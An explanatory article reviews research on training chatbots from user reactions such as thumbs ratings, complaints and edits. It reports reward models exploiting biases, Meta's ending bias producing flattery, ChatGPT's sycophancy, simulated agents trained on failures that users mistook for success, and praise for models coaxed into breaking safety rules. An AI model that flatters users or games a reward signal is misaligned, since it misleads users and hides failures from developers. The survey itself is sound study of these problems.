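People who use a chatbot react to far more answers than paid labellers could judge. They click thumbs up or down, complain, rephrase the request or carry on. If quantity can make up for quality in any kind of feedback, it should in this kind. But users can only react to what they notice about an answer, and they often can't tell whether the model did what they asked.

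### From a reaction to a label

A preference label compares two answers, but a user who reacts to an answer has usually seen only one. One of the two main solutions is to train a model to predict the reaction, then use the predicted chance of a thumbs-up as a score. The other is to treat an answer that drew a complaint as the rejected half of a pair and find a better answer to go with it. If the user edits the answer, the pair is already complete, with her version as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

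| Signal | What a developer may take it to mean | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The answer was good or bad | The user liked or disliked the whole conversation |
| Continuing the conversation | The answer was engaging | The answer was incomplete |
| Rephrasing the request | The answer missed the point | The first request was unclear |
| Complaint or correction | The answer was wrong | The user wanted something she hadn't mentioned |
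| Edit | The new version is better | The new version suits this user's taste |

### How often users react, and who they are

Users rarely rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 answers, or 0.6%. At that rate, a product that gives 100 million answers a day would still collect 600,000 ratings a day.

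The developers' next messages were more informative. A language model detected negative sentiment in about 7% of all messages and positive sentiment in about 1%. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the model's labels were right for 85% of the negative messages and 69% of the positive ones.

Estimates of how often users of public chatbots give feedback vary with what counts as feedback. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a collection of about 89,000 ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 had found dissatisfaction in 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback in more than half of the later messages in long conversations. They counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback, and many of their conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had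 already found feedback.

Complaints outnumber praise in all three studies. A satisfied user can just leave, while a dissatisfied one has to explain the problem to get what she needs. Silence is hard to interpret because a user who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up.

Users can also praise a model for the wrong reasons. Liu and colleagues compared prompts that led to praise with random prompts from two sources: WildChat, which offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs, and LMSYS, where many visitors came to test chatbots. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic. They were the best written in WildChat but the worst written in LMSYS, where many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Whether a developer who rewards praised answers is rewarding good work or harmful compliance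 may therefore depend on the product.

### Using what a complaint says

Unlike a thumbs-down, a complaint often includes an explanation of what was wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether that explanation is useful for training. They took prompts whose answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers. In one condition they gave it only the original request, and in the other they added the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations per condition.

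GPT-4 scored the trained models on the short, hand-written questions of MT-Bench and on WildBench, a set of longer and more complex requests from real users.

| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, without and with the complaint | WildBench, without and with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53, 6.68 | 28.7, 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87, 5.86 | 49.0, 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38, 6.86 | 28.0, 23.4 |
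| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77, 6.32 | 51.7, 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved scores in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and lowered them in all four WildBench comparisons. Even without the complaints, most models improved on their starting scores by imitating a stronger model. Vicuna started at 6.09 on MT-Bench and 26.0 on WildBench, and Mistral started at 3.09 and −19.0.

The WildBench result may be partly because the complaint contains information the model won't have when it answers the next user. Suppose someone asks for a plot, then asks for a label on the y-axis. GPT-4o-mini writes an answer with the label, and the smaller model learns to give that answer to the original request. This is useful if most people want the label. But if the user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, the model learns to give a vegan recipe when asked only for pasta. Liu and colleagues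 suggest that learning to guess what users want but haven't said may make a model follow clear instructions less closely, and WildBench has more requests with clear instructions.

The data were also noisy. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the logs. On conversations that people had labelled in full, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 39% contained none, so many of the supposed complaints used in training may not have been complaints.

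Ignoring the content of the feedback and using only whether it was positive or negative was no better. When the researchers trained Vicuna to favour answers that users had praised in LMSYS and avoid those they had complained about, its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

### What a model judge misses

The judge could also be at fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback leads to real fixes that AI judges miss. They took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly on programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert one small error into each, such as a reversed condition in code. It did this in four ways, giving 2,000 flawed answers. The model also wrote feedback in the role of the user. It and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each tried to improve the flawed answers with and without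 that feedback.

| What the feedback said | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare statement that something was wrong helped the models, especially the smaller one. On 1,000 examples with feedback from real conversations, Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

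Don-Yehiya and colleagues then showed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original request and both revisions, and asked which revision was better. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it in 81% of cases for Qwen but only 55% for Gemini 3 Flash. On the real conversations, it did so in 54% and 34% of cases. In the remaining cases, the judge either declared a tie or chose the unfixed answer.

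The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, seems to share blind spots with Gemini 3 Flash, the model it evaluates. If Flash couldn't find an error without help, the judge was likely to miss it too and choose between the answers on other grounds. It tended to reward changes of style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback. A developer who relies on such a judge could discard feedback that corrected mistakes the model couldn't find itself.

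The evidence is strong for the inserted errors, because the researchers knew what had gone wrong and human checks mostly agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed it. On real conversations, the automatic verdicts agreed poorly with the human checks (a kappa of 0.24), so the 34% figure is much less certain. The simulated users were also always right about the error. The researchers did not train a model, so the study shows that good feedback can improve the answer it refers to, but not that a model will learn from it. The study does weaken Liu and colleagues' negative result, because all of their scores came from AI judges or reward models.

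### Rejecting answers that drew complaints

DRIFT learns from complaints without needing a person or a stronger model to write a better answer. It uses the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected one. The model in training reads the whole conversation, including the complaint, and writes a new answer, which becomes the chosen one. After a round of DPO, the improved model writes new chosen answers for the next round. Wang and colleagues first trained each model on 491 pairs from conversations in which the user went from dissatisfied to satisfied, then on about 11,000 complaints.

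| Model | Stage | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Start | 48.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 42.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After two rounds of DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Start | 55.1 | 36.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | After the 491 pairs | 54.9 | 40.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | After two rounds of DRIFT | 58.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 |

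Both models gained about three points on WildBench. The large gains on AlpacaEval 2 mostly disappear after adjusting for length, and nearly all of the remaining gain came from the 491 initial pairs. The 11,000 complaints slightly lowered the larger model's adjusted score.

It is also unclear how much the complaints contributed. The rejected answers came from older ChatGPT models and the chosen ones from Qwen2.5, so the pairs may have taught a difference between models, much as Geng and colleagues' pairs of small models did. Repeating the training with ChatGPT answers that nobody had complained about would test this. Wang and colleagues didn't run that control, but they applied the method to UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge rather than users. The WildBench gains there were about as large, at 1.7 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. So the method works, but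 most of its benefit may not depend on user dissatisfaction.

### How a polite reaction becomes a bad lesson

A model that keeps learning from its users can also get worse quickly. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 simulations in which a small model works by day and trains each night on the attempts that a judge accepts as successful. In most of them, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had to find and buy products in a simulated shop. It initially scored about 13 out of 100 on held-out tasks, mainly because it seldom completed a purchase. Training on attempts that had actually succeeded raised the score to about 62 within a week.

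In one experiment the judge was a second model that read only the shopper's request and reaction. Three of the five runs collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In one of the attempts responsible, a shopper asked for loafers in size 6.5, the model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction its top score, so the failed attempt became a training example. Each night's training at this stage used at most six examples, and one to three like this were enough to teach the model not to buy. After that it had almost no successes to learn from, and more shoppers politely gave up. In the three runs that collapsed, 96 to 100% of training examples were failures.

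Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. When users complained politely or gave up, this cut the share of reactions misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed because of a single misread reaction.

But the stricter judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for runs that trained on the true outcomes. By day 60 the four surviving runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of their training examples were failures. The cause is still unknown, but a run limited to two verified successes a day would show whether the shortage of examples caused the decline.

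### When the user cannot check the result

Kongsilp also tested a customer-service benchmark in which the customers, unlike the shoppers, couldn't always tell whether they had got what they wanted. The model had to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, never saw. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The model failed to do it, but the customer believed the flights were cancelled and said thank you. The judge correctly read this as approval, so the model was trained on the failed conversation as if it had succeeded.

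About 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures like this. Interpreting the customers' reactions more accurately would not have helped, because the customers didn't know anything was wrong.

Youden's index helps explain the result. It is the judge's approval rate for successful conversations minus its approval rate for failed ones, and its sign determines whether a noisy reward pushes a model towards right answers or wrong ones. Before any training, the judge approved 50% of the successful retail conversations and 6% of the failed ones, an index of 0.44. On airline tasks it approved 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, an index of −0.24. If a quarter of airline conversations succeed, only about 6% of the approved ones would be successes. Some airline tasks require the model to refuse a request, which may be why the judge approved conversations less often when the model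 did the job properly than when it appeared to grant the request.

After 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on these reactions had fallen from 25% to 2% on airline tasks, while the same model trained on verified successes had risen from 28% to 35%. Across all tasks, however, both kinds of training lowered the score, from 23% to 4% with user reactions and from 23% to 13% with verified successes. Part of the damage therefore came from the training itself, and with three runs of each kind, the difference in overall scores could be chance.

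Kongsilp advises trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions. The users were all simulated and the models tiny, so the rates may not carry over to real products. The advice is still sound for any model, because a reaction can't contain information the user never had. It also fits Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which readers with little time approved wrong answers because the arguments for them were convincing.

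### User signals in Meta's chatbots

The most detailed account from a real product is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's main aim was engagement rather than correctness. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests on randomly chosen users.

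Meta trained its main reward model on comparisons of answers by trained annotators. The researchers also trained smaller models to predict five user signals: whether the user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write explicit feedback. In a small study, the models that predicted continuing and thumbs-up ranked versions of the chatbot mostly as the main reward model did, so they looked like a cheap substitute for annotators.

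They turned out to be unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues name four biases that a policy could exploit:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and wait for the final answer. A model trained on their thumbs learns to give long answers when it should first ask what the user means.
- **Ending bias.** Users often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. The reward model credits the flattery.
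- **Inconsistent ratios.** Some uses, such as romantic role-play, get a different mix of positive and negative reactions from others, such as making images. The reward model can predict reactions by recognizing the kind of conversation without judging the answer.
- **Confounding context.** A user who is already pleased tends to react well to the next answer too. The reward model learns to look at her earlier mood instead of the latest answer.

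In all four cases, the model predicts the reaction correctly but for the wrong reason. This explains how a signal can rank existing versions as the annotators do and still fail as a training target. Among ordinary answers, the better ones may also get more thumbs-up. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward whatever gets more thumbs-up, and adding a compliment is easier than being more helpful.

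Nie and colleagues say that the ending bias reproduced the sycophancy OpenAI had identified in ChatGPT. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Meta's findings describe one way that thumbs ratings could cause this, but they can't show how much the ratings contributed to OpenAI's update. Sycophancy can also come from paid annotators' labels, so its presence alone doesn't show where it came from.

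Meta kept the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but for a more limited purpose. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward models rank them, with these predictions as extra scores, and the top-ranked answer becomes an example for the next version to imitate. The predictions can still favour a flattering answer, but only one the model has already written, and they can't keep pushing the model towards more extreme flattery within the same training run.

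### What volume does to mistakes

Large amounts of data did help with disagreement between annotators. Nie and colleagues took pairs of answers from user conversations and had three annotators judge each pair. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using the choice of one randomly picked annotator. On test pairs with unanimous judgments, the first model was right 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%, up from 66.8% before training. The randomly picked choices contained more mistakes but covered more pairs, and the mistakes seem to have averaged out.

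Collecting more votes doesn't correct a bias that voters share. Suppose 40% of voters give a thumbs-up to an answer that corrects a user's mistake, and 45% give one to an answer that agrees with the mistake. With 100 votes on each, the wrong answer scores higher about three times in four. With 10,000 votes on each, it scores higher almost every time, so the extra votes make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

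Over-optimization can look like success, as it did with Meta's twelfth version. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But a reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the test on real users, the share who engaged barely changed, and those who did used the product 2.9% less. The new version also used far more emojis.

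Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the reward model in general, so it is not direct evidence against using thumbs ratings. They now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and try to keep the win rate below 65%. That limit is based mainly on one failed version, but the comparison behind it is useful because more data from the same users would not have revealed the problem.
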